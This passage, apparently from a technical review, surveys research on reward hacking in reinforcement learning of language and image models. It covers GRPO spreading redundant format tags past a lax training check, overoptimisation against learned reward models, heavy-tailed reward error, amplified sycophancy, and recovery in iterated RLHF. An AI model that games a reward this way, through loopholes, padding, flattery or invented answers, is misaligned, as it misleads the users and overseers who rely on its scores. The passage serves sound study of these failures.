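On MATH500, four updates per batch raised average accuracy from 43.8% to 72.1% while Pass@64 fell by almost five points, the pattern Yue and colleagues described. The training did not include instruction following or coding. On instruction following, even one update per batch reduced Pass@64 from 80.5% to 72.9%, although average accuracy rose. On coding, both measures rose.

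The loss is therefore avoidable at 64 attempts, and it depends on how heavily training reuses its data. The results don't show what would happen with many more attempts, which would give the base model more chances to catch up. Pass@k also counts any correct final answer, even one reached by faulty reasoning or a lucky guess, and luck contributes more as k grows.

More recent results mainly compare trained models with each other. Xu and colleagues report that OPEFO reached a pass@64 of 68.4% on AIME 2024 and GRPO reached 65.6%, a difference of less than one question. The higher clipping limit beat GRPO at eight attempts, 50.2% to 45.1%, but scored lower than GRPO at 64 attempts, with 63.3%. More entropy therefore does not guarantee that additional attempts will solve more questions. Xu and colleagues give no pass@k for the base model, so their figures don't show whether any of these methods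 let the model solve questions it couldn't solve before training.

### A format check with a gap in it

A reward can be faulty even when its answer check is sound. In *R2PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on school-level maths questions with one reward for the correct answer and another for the correct format, which meant putting the reasoning and the final answer inside separate pairs of tags. The training check required only that the tags were present. The evaluation program required each pair to appear exactly once, so a response with several reasoning blocks passed the training check but failed the evaluation.

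For a long time the difference hardly mattered. The share of GRPO's answers with format errors, measured on 100 test questions, rose late and then quickly:

| Training step | Answers with format errors |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.125% |
| 2,000 | 2.75% |
| 2,500 | 6.875% |
| 3,000 | 46.625% |

In the examples that Wang and colleagues print, the model splits its reasoning into several tagged blocks and still gets the right answer. The extra tags did not affect the training reward, so two correct answers, one with extra tags and one without, had the same advantage. The tags may have spread by chance, like a neutral bit in a genetic algorithm, or because they happened to occur in answers that were correct for other reasons. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. A KL penalty of 0.04 towards the starting model did not prevent the spread.

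Wang and colleagues' method, R2PO, adds a small extra output layer that generates the training answers and is removed before the model is used. In one version, this layer gets a larger reward for outcomes that are rare within a group, much like inverse-probability scaling. To test whether R2PO resists the fault, they inserted redundant tags into successful answers for ten steps and then trained normally for 100. The error rate rose to 0.875% with GRPO and stayed at zero with R2PO. This is weak evidence that the extra layer makes the model immune to the fault, because the difference is small and the GRPO run started from an error rate of 0.125% at step 2,000, whereas the earlier measurement at that step was 2.75%.

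The spread of the tags is a different problem from the loss of variety among correct answers. A policy that always solves a question by the same valid method loses nothing on that question, and its pass@k is 100% for every k. It may do worse on a related question that needs another method, or after the reward changes. More variety in training helps with both, but it can't correct a policy that has settled on a loophole and so scores well in training but badly by the true reward. Neither entropy nor the training score distinguishes that policy from one that has settled on a valid method. Wang and colleagues noticed the tags only because they evaluated the model with a stricter program than the one used in training.

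The variety of the policy's answers affects how easily it recovers once somebody corrects the check. Suppose the error rate is the same for every question. At a rate of 46.6%, about 99% of groups of eight would contain answers both with and without the extra tags, so GRPO could start removing the tags at once. If the rate had reached 99.9% before the correction, only about one group in 125 would contain an answer without them. In the other groups, every answer would fail the format check, so GRPO would have no example of the right format to favour.

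## Language models trained against a fixed learned reward model

A program can check the final answer to a maths question, but not the clarity of a summary or the helpfulness of advice. For tasks like summarising and advising, developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then train the policy against the reward model's scores. In the simplest form of this procedure, known as RLHF, the reward model stays fixed, so the policy can exploit the same errors in it for the whole run.

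### Turning comparisons into scores

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The standard way to fit it uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(y₁) − r(y₂)])).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted probability of being chosen. An answer that leads by 1 point has a 73% probability, and one that leads by 3 points has a 95% probability. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every answer's score doesn't change them.

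The comparisons used to train the reward model cover a tiny fraction of the answers a policy could write. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. As training moves the policy away from its starting point, the reward model has to extrapolate further from its training data. Even a slightly reworded answer is usually absent from that data, which helps explain why scores can change with the wording alone.

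The reward model may also rely on a cue that happened to correlate with quality in the comparisons. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives length and style as examples. If longer answers in the data were usually more complete, the reward model can learn to reward length, and it will keep doing so even when every answer is complete and further length is padding. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, a typical result is verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful.

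### A large model in place of the human

Measuring this damage with human judges is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model defined the true reward and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

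They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the unchanged starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, here with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the algorithm from which GRPO takes its clipping. For both, they measured the KL divergence D from the starting policy. For best-of-n it follows from n alone:

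D = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Choosing the best of 1,000 answers thus costs 5.9 nats. With d = √D, and with the starting policy's gold score set to zero, two curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and that curve then correctly predicted the gold score up to n = 60,000. They warn that the curve for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy.

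Both gold-score curves rise and then fall. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25, the score peaks at 4 nats, or choosing among about 148 answers, and returns to its starting level at 16 nats, or about 24 million answers. With reinforcement learning, the score returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

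Larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons led to better gold scores, but proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Optimisation improved the gold score less for a policy with 6 billion parameters than for one with 1.2 billion, and the two policies' scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so a safe KL limit for one method does not apply to the other.

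### What later work confirmed and changed

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same rise and fall in quality for best-of-n selection, RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Quality can start to fall before training has completed one pass through the data.

A faulty proxy does not always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which the true reward may also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The damage depends on which answers the proxy overrates. A proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly.

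Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. A policy that has learned from M comparisons and stays within K nats of the starting policy can then improve the average true reward by at most

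σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The amount of data limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of m normal draws lies only about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean. If every answer is relevant, 3,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.2 standard deviations, and 300,000 allow 5.2, so a hundred times as much data raises the limit by about a quarter. Doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 nats more KL divergence.

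To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them into 300,000 comparisons. The square-root-of-logarithm form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. The formula gives the best performance the data can support, but it does not predict how far the true reward falls when a policy goes past the limit.

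This study, like the earlier one, measures agreement with a larger "gold" model, so neither can detect a fault that the gold model shares with its proxies.

### When a KL penalty does not protect

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty acted only like stopping training early. The penalty is meant to limit the damage by keeping the policy near the kind of answers the reward model was trained on. But the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and at any given distance a penalised policy scored no better than an unpenalised one. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

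In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as true utility plus an error, and show that a penalty can fail completely when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are relatively common. Some policies then earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than the starting model. When the error is light-tailed, extreme values become rare very quickly, and weakening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach any level of utility.

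A small calculation shows why. Suppose a policy takes the answers with the largest errors, which the reference policy hardly ever gives, and makes them somewhat more common. The table compares an error that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a heavy-tailed error that exceeds any value t above 1 with probability 1/t²:

| Probability of these answers in the reference policy | Probability in the new policy | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in average reward, normal error | Rise in average reward, heavy-tailed error |
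|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 0.082 | 0.050 | 20 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.007 | 2,000 |

With normally distributed error, the policy gains little by favouring rarer answers. With heavy-tailed error, the policy in the second row moves less and gets a hundred times as much learned reward. If the size of the error is unrelated to quality, the answers the policy favours are no better than average, so the true reward does not change. A stronger KL penalty does not help, because the policy can always favour even rarer answers. The total Z in the formula for the KL-regularised optimum is infinite, so no optimum exists.

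The argument applies only if rewards have no upper limit. A model that writes texts of limited length has a finite number of possible answers, so an optimum exists, though it may still be a bad policy. Kwa and colleagues also searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found the scores consistent with light-tailed error. Their result is therefore mainly a warning about future sources of reward.

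The true reward can fall even when the proxy's errors are not heavy-tailed. Gao and colleagues show that if error and true reward are independent and both normal, the true reward keeps rising with the proxy, but more slowly. When the two have equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward adds half a point of true reward. The gold scores they measured fell, so the errors in their proxies must have had another distribution or depended on the kind of answer.

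### How selection amplifies the spurious part

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, considers errors that depend on the answer. He splits the reward into two parts,

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is the probability that an answer is acceptable, s is a spurious feature that raters happened to favour, and α is the weight on the true part. In his example α is 0.6 and there are three possible answers:

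| Answer | Probability in the reference policy | True quality q | Spurious feature s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Overrated | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Under the reference policy, reward and quality are positively correlated, so a test on ordinary answers would make the reward model look sound. Gans shows that the average quality falls from 0.743 to 0.4 as the KL penalty weakens towards zero. Calculating the optimum for penalties in between reveals a rise before the fall:

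| Penalty β | Good, fair and overrated answers | Average reward | Average true quality | Policy entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 77%, 19%, 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.64 |
| 0.03 | 92%, 1%, 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 77%, 0%, 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.54 |
| 0.005 | 31%, 0%, 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 | 0.62 |
| 0.001 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 | 0.00 |

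At first the policy improves mainly by producing fewer fair answers, which are correctly scored below good ones. Once the fair answers are gone, it can increase its reward only by replacing good answers with overrated ones. If the overrated answer had a spurious score of 0.8 instead of 1.0, its reward would be 0.56, and weakening the penalty would bring the average quality close to 0.9.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies similar reasoning to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its users whether or not they are right. If sycophantic answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers, stronger optimisation makes them more common. Even stronger optimisation can reverse this effect, because rare answers with extremely high rewards may dominate.

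### Whether variety and quality fall together

In Gans's example, as β decreases from 0.03 to 0.005, average quality drops from 0.861 to 0.555 while policy entropy doubles. Entropy rises because the policy is shifting from one answer to another and uses both during the shift. Monitoring only for falling entropy would therefore miss the decline in quality.

Of the two narrowest policies in the table, the one at β = 0.03 gives the good answer 92% of the time, and the one at β = 0.001 almost always gives the worst answer. If somebody removed the spurious part of the reward, the first policy would need little correction. The second gives the good answer only about once in 20 million draws, so a learner that relies on samples would hardly ever encounter it.

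The best-known early evidence on variety in real language models comes from Kirk and colleagues. In 2023 they compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Models trained with RLHF performed better on new kinds of input but gave less varied answers, so a loss of variety can accompany a real improvement.

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) looks for the point at which quality declines by comparing policies' answers to 64 prompts at successive checkpoints. The policies were about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Two commercial language models rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 10. The paper counts a change as reward hacking if the reward model's score rose while the main judge's score fell. For example, an answer about tax software first named real products and later recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". Its reward rose from −0.375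 to −0.198, while the judges' scores fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4.

Without a KL penalty, 37 of 256 changes (14.5%) met the definition. This is weak evidence that the policy was exploiting the reward model, because about 34 would have met it by chance if the two scores had moved independently in the 120 cases where both moved. The rate also did not rise or fall steadily with the penalty. It was 7.4% at a β of 0.001, 0.8% at 0.01 and 9.4% at 0.03.

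Abahana also tested whether earlier measurements could predict reward hacking. Given one change that turned out to be hacking and one that did not, his statistical model ranked them correctly 82% of the time, though the same prompts appeared in its training and test data. Answers with a larger share of different words were more likely to go wrong later, while those with a larger share of different word pairs were less likely to. He warns against treating these relationships as causal. Both measures describe variety within one answer, so they would not detect a policy that gives the same well-worded answer every time.

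The numbers are clearer for image models. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator FLUX.1 Dev against HPS-v2.1, a reward model fitted to human choices between images. HPS-v2.1 favours smooth, glossy pictures. Chen and colleagues call the resulting loss of variety "preference mode collapse". Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 800 prompts each for people's identities, artistic styles, layouts and photographic tones.

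The table compares two existing training methods with their own, D²-Align. GenEval is a separate test of whether an image contains what the prompt asked for. Higher is better except for similarity of faces:

| Model and training reward | HPS-v2.1 | GenEval | Similarity of faces | Range of styles | Range of layouts | Range of tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before training | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
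| DanceGRPO, HPS-v2.1 | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS-v2.1 | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| D²-Align, HPS-v2.1 | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO with HPS-v2.1 alone earned the highest reward but did worst on GenEval and on all four measures of variety. Variety and accuracy need not fall together, though. The models in the last two rows have the same reward and GenEval score, but D²-Align covers a much wider range of styles.

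D²-Align changes the reward before it trains the generator. The reward model, HPS-v2.1, scores an image by comparing a numerical representation of it with one of the prompt. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of a glossy image. Their method learns a similar adjustment to the prompt's representation, then keeps it fixed while training the generator on the adjusted score.

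The prompts in DivGenBench ask for particular faces, styles and tones, so a model that always produces the same face fails to follow them. The loss of variety it measures is therefore bad by definition, unlike the loss of alternative wordings for a good answer. Chen and colleagues (CVPR 2026) designed both the benchmark and the method that did best on it. Scores from other automatic metrics conflicted with GenEval's, and two of these metrics, ImageReward and Q-Align, scored Flow-GRPO's images slightly higher than the original model's.

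### Training with an uncertain reward

Best-of-n sampling can limit the harm from a faulty reward because it leaves the policy unchanged and uses the reward model only to choose among n answers. Gans favours this when the objective may change. Once the reward model is corrected, best-of-n uses the new scores immediately, and the policy can still produce all the answers it could before. The drawback is that every request needs n answers, and Gans accepts that training the preference into the policy can be better when there is time to generate only a few.

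If the policy has to be trained, a single reward model can be replaced by an ensemble of reward models that were trained from different random starting points or on different data. A cautious version uses the lowest of their scores. Suppose three models give a good answer 0.60, 0.62 and 0.64, and an overrated one 0.38, 0.64 and 0.90. Averaging the scores ranks the overrated answer higher by 0.02, while taking the minimum ranks the good one higher by 0.22. Aouad and colleagues cite studies by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues as evidence that ensembles can reduce overoptimisation.

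An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. If the raters favoured long answers, reward models trained on their choices will probably all reward padding. Members that learn from different kinds of data are less likely to share a mistake. In a simple case from Chen and colleagues' table, Flow-GRPO received a second reward from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. Its GenEval score rose from 0.517 to 0.636 and all four measures of variety improved, though three of them stayed below the original model's level. Avoiding answers on which the reward models disagree also reduces variety, because some of those answers are good but unlike the training data.

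Abahana tested a penalty on uncertainty that needs only one reward model. He scored each answer four times, each time switching off a random 10% of the connections in the model's scoring layer. He then subtracted a multiple of the spread of the four scores from the reward. The share of changes that he classed as reward hacking fell from 14.5% to 11.3% with a weak penalty and to 10.9% with a stronger one. The 95% interval for the stronger penalty's effect runs from a fall of 9.4 percentage points to a rise of 2.3, so the experiment does not establish a benefit.

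These methods use uncertainty to lower the scores of doubtful answers. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) instead treats it as a reason to keep several answers. Its objective, ROSA, uses a probability distribution over plausible reward functions. The policy draws n answers, and the best one is scored under each reward function. The policy's score is the average of these best scores over the distribution, so different answers can be best under different reward functions.

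If two equally plausible reward functions each give 1 point to a different answer and nothing to the other, every mixture of the two answers scores 0.5 under the ordinary average reward. With ROSA and two draws, always giving the same answer still scores 0.5, but an even split scores 0.75 because the two draws are more likely to include the rewarded answer. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that with any number of equally likely reward functions of this kind, and at least two draws, the only optimal policy gives each rewarded answer the same probability.

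The number of draws, n, still affects training. With ten reward functions, the curvature of the objective around the optimum is 2 for two draws, 57 for 20 and 0.3 for 100. When the curvature is low, the gradient is weak near the optimum and the policy is slow to reach it, so GX-Chen and colleagues suggest using fewer draws than twice the number of reward functions.

They say the variety loses no expected reward, which is true when the reward functions are equally likely. If one has a probability of 80% and the other 20%, the optimal policy for two draws divides its answers 80 to 20. A user who receives a single answer then gets 0.68 points on average, compared with 0.8 if the policy always gave the answer favoured by the more likely function. In return, the policy still gives the other answer 20% of the time. If that answer turns out to be right, 83% of groups of eight answers will contain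 it, and the learner can respond to the correction immediately.

ROSA requires a set of plausible reward functions that includes one favouring the right answer. If all of them overrate the same bad answer, the optimal policy gives only that answer. To correct such an error, developers must retrain the reward model on new comparisons that include the overrated answer.

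## A reward model retrained over four rounds

In iterated RLHF, people compare answers written by the latest policy, and developers refit the reward model to these comparisons before training the policy again. The policy has learned to give answers that the old reward model overrated, so these answers appear in the new comparisons and people can mark them down. This brings the proxy reward closer to the true one, but a policy that has adapted to the faulty version may be unable to adapt to the new one.

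Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this with a known true reward. They followed the gold-model set-up of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), in which the gold model is much larger than the proxies because human preferences are too complex for a small network to capture. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models 70 or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion. Each round had four steps:

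1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model chose the better answer in each pair.
3. A new proxy reward model, which started from the same checkpoint every time, learned from the comparisons.
4. PPO trained the policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps.

Wolf and colleagues ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds and one with four. The KL penalty was only 0.0001 points per nat, which made overoptimisation easy to provoke. A policy that moved 200 nats from its reference policy would lose just 0.02 points of reward.

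### Three choices between rounds

Developers have to decide what to carry over from one round to the next. Wolf and colleagues compared several options for each part of the process:

| What carries over | Options tested |
|---|---|
| Preference data | the latest round only; all rounds; an equal sample from each round, with the total held constant |
| Reward models | the newest only; the average score of all; the lowest score of all; one model with averaged weights |
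| Policy at the start of a round | the original model; the policy from the last round; a mixture of old and new weights |

The original model here is the policy after supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning.

In the first round, the gold score rose and then fell, and it turned negative once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the original model. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score even at that distance, whichever data they used. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed each round. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

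Average scores miss part of the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues also rescaled both rewards to the same mean and variance and compared their whole distributions. The difference between the distributions grew again at high KL in every round, and fastest in the first. A retrained reward model is accurate for answers like those in its latest data, but further optimisation still leads the policy to produce answers unlike those.

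Keeping all the preference data worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, the reward model had 4,000 comparisons to learn from instead of 1,000. Much of the benefit may come from the larger number alone, since Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The equal sample supports this explanation, because it mixed old and new comparisons without increasing the total and did only slightly better than the latest data alone. The study did not include a run with 4,000 new comparisons from the latest policy, which would show whether the old ones add anything more. The compute needed to train the reward model also grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

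Combining reward models was a less effective way to use earlier rounds. Suppose a good answer scores 0.6 under all four reward models. A padded answer scores 2.0 under the first, which overrates padding, and 0.3 under the other three. The newest model ranks the two correctly, but averaging all four gives the padded answer 0.725, which brings back an error that retraining had removed. Averaging can help when only the newest model is wrong, and taking the lowest score works in both cases.

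With 70-million-parameter reward models, using the average score was not significantly better than using the newest model's score. Averaging the models' weights also made little difference, but it needs only one reward model during training, while an ensemble needs four in the fourth round. With 160-million-parameter models, the methods that used the average or lowest score improved more than any other and came close to the results of keeping all the data.

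### Where the policy starts each round

Restarting from the original model was the most robust choice. Continuing from the last round's policy, with an equal sample of the data, did worst. A policy that used the same sampling rule but restarted from the original model each round improved in every round, so the starting point probably explains the failure. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because each policy also generated the answers used to train its own reward models.

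The continued policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its mean gold score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth round. Wolf and colleagues state generally that the last round was the best for every method, which is hard to reconcile with these results. Scores fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula have no natural zero, so the gap between the continued and restarted policies is more informative than a score's sign.

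Restarting took no extra computation in this experiment, since every policy trained for 6,000 steps per round. But it meant that only the last 6,000 of the 24,000 steps directly shaped the final policy. The other 18,000 contributed only through the comparisons they made possible. A policy that restarts every round may never learn a skill that takes longer than one round to learn.

Interpolation is a compromise. It sets every weight of the new starting policy to

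(1 − η) × old starting weight + η × trained weight,

where η lies between 0 and 1. A value of 1 continues from the trained policy, and a value of 0 returns to the previous starting point. Each round therefore keeps a share η of its movement. If every round moved the weights equally far in the same direction, a policy with η = 0.5 would begin the fourth round one and a half such moves from the original model, compared with three for a continued policy. Interpolation slows the drift but does not undo it.

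Interpolated policies improved steadily on average but did not catch up with restarted ones. Individual runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover. The larger reward model helped interpolation considerably, perhaps because the policies overoptimised less before their weights were mixed. Wolf and colleagues suggest that interpolation might match restarting after more rounds, but they did not test this.

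### Missing samples or a network that learns badly

Wolf and colleagues say the continued policy failed because entropy falls during prolonged optimisation. This would fit the two-solution example, in which a learner with a narrow policy almost never drew the answer with the higher corrected score. But they plot gold scores and KL divergence, not entropy, and a policy can move far from its reference without becoming narrow. In Gans's example, entropy rose as quality fell.

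Another possible cause is loss of plasticity, a reduction in a network's ability to learn new targets. A policy that has lost only its variety fails because it never produces the better answers, so it should improve once they are added to its training data. A network that has lost plasticity would still learn slowly from those answers. The feedback loop may also be the cause, since a policy that has gone wrong supplies the reward model's next training data. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) analyses that possibility.

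The clearest evidence for loss of plasticity comes from supervised learning, where the training data don't depend on the learner's actions. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network to classify images into five classes, then added five more at a time. At first, the network did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes. By the time it had 100 classes, its accuracy was 5% lower than that of the network trained from scratch, averaged over 30 runs. Both networks had all the images, so missing samples can't explain the difference.

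Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot with PPO and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The robot walked well until the first change and then got worse with each one. Even with constant friction, performance collapsed after rising for about 3 million steps, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning makes it hard to distinguish between a learner's ability to learn and its ability to collect useful data.

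In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) separated two possible causes of an agent's failure, poor data and an inability to learn from it. They trained an agent to control a simulated four-legged robot and updated its networks nine times per step, which made it perform badly. They then gave all its data to a new agent with fresh networks, which improved quickly and approached the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected good enough data but could not learn from it. In another experiment, they updated an agent 100,000 times on its first 100 observations, and it had still not recovered after almost a million new ones.

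Their remedy was to reset some or all of the network's layers to random values at regular intervals and keep the stored data. The table gives the average over the middle half of the results, on different scales for the games and the robots:

| Algorithm and tasks | Layers reset | Steps between resets | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | last of 5 | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
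| SAC, simulated robots | all | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through a camera | last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

The 95% intervals overlap for SAC but not for the other two. Scores dropped after each reset but soon recovered because the agent could relearn from its stored data. Also erasing that data badly hurt performance. Wolf and colleagues' best configuration similarly discards the policy's recent weights and keeps every comparison, but it resets the policy to a trained language model instead of random values.

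An agent can lose plasticity even when its policy has high entropy. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on Atari games and simulated robots, and performance collapsed in three of six games and three of four robot tasks. In the collapse they examined most closely, the policy's entropy was already high, so an entropy bonus would not have helped. Nearly all the units in the network's last hidden layer had stopped responding to the input, and as a result the agent chose its actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every situation. Its networks had also become worse at fitting new targets.

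### Evidence from language models

In language models, low entropy and poor learning often occur together. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on worked maths solutions and then trained it with GRPO. After two passes through the solutions, the model's entropy was 0.184, and GRPO raised its average score on eight benchmarks by 7.9 points. After 32 passes, its entropy was 0.024 and the gain was 4.9 points.

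*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) attributes such failures to missing samples. A narrow policy writes eight nearly identical answers, so GRPO gets no training signal. For one overtrained policy, the share of correct answers fell from 8.5% at step 50 of GRPO to 2.0% at step 200. If that share were the same for every problem, the proportion of groups of eight with at least one correct answer would have dropped from 51% to 15%. The policy could still solve most of the same problems with enough attempts.

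Liu and colleagues' measurements fit that account less well. Their overtrained model had larger gradients than the other model during GRPO, but its weights changed less. Too little variety in the answers should make gradients smaller on average, although a few groups with a rare answer could produce very large ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had lost plasticity.

They repaired the overtrained model by setting its weights halfway between their overtrained and original values. After GRPO, this model averaged 17.0, compared with 14.9 without the repair. They then reset a small fraction of neurons, those most responsible for overconfident predictions, to their original values. This raised the average after GRPO to 17.5, even though the repaired model had scored lower than the overtrained one before GRPO (5.4 compared with 10.0). It is uncertain whether resetting neurons helps,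 because two of the four fractions they tried led to averages below 17.0. For an 8-billion-parameter model tested on tool use and general knowledge, the full method raised the average after GRPO from 52.5 to 53.9.

This supports interpolation as a remedy but does not identify the cause, because moving the weights back also restores entropy. The reward also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment does not show how well a repaired model would follow a corrected reward.

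The amount of training alone makes loss of plasticity an unlikely explanation for Wolf and colleagues' result. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary, on eight languages in turn. At intervals, they tested how fast a copy of each model learned Vietnamese. All the models eventually learned it more slowly, and larger ones held out longer. The number of 5-billion-token training blocks before the decline began was roughly

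T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269,

where P is the number of parameters. For the largest model, this gives about 138 blocks, or 690 billion tokens. Wolf and colleagues' batches contained 32 answers of up to 256 tokens each, so four rounds would come to only about 200 million tokens.

However, the formula describes ordinary text prediction, in which the model keeps receiving new text. Nikishin and colleagues caused lasting damage by reusing just 100 observations, and PPO also makes several updates from each batch. Moalla and colleagues found that more updates per batch made their networks deteriorate faster. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also looked for a warning sign inside the network, such as growing weights or inactive units, but no single measure tracked the decline in every model.

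Falling entropy is therefore a reasonable explanation for the failed recovery, but Wolf and colleagues have not established it. The network may instead have lost plasticity. Restarting from the original model avoids both problems, so its success does not show which one caused the failure. A direct test would train the continued policy and the original model on the same good answers. If the continued policy learned them as fast as the original model, it had only lacked samples of them, but if it learned more slowly, its network had lost plasticity.

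### Going back less far

Developers can also recover a collapsed policy without returning to the original model. *Long-MDR* restores the policy and optimiser state from the last checkpoint before entropy collapsed, then resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate until the reward reaches a new plateau. Like triggered hypermutation, this adds variation only when something seems to have gone wrong, but it also reverses the collapse. It keeps more of the training than a full restart. If the reward model is faulty, however, the policy may have learned to exploit the reward well before its entropy collapsed, so the restored policy may already do so.

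*RLoop* (2025) preserves progress as data instead of weights. Each cycle starts by fine-tuning the original model on a small set of successful answers from earlier training. In its experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning broke down at around step 750, after the gradients grew sharply, while gradients under RLoop stayed small. This method could reduce the progress lost by restarting in iterated RLHF, but only if the answers are chosen with the corrected reward. Fine-tuning on answers that the old reward model overrated would reproduce the fault in the new policy.

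Dohare and colleagues' method, continual backpropagation, prevents the loss of plasticity during training by resetting a tiny proportion of the network's least-used units at every step, much as random immigrants replace part of the population in an evolutionary algorithm. It eliminated the 5% loss in the image experiment. Combined with a small penalty on large weights, it also largely preserved the walking robot's ability to adapt. It does not make a language model's answers more varied, so it would not help a policy whose only problem is a lack of varied samples.

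Shorter rounds would give a policy less time to exploit any one error. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) takes this approach furthest by making small updates to the reward model while the policy is still training.

### Small models and a simulated human

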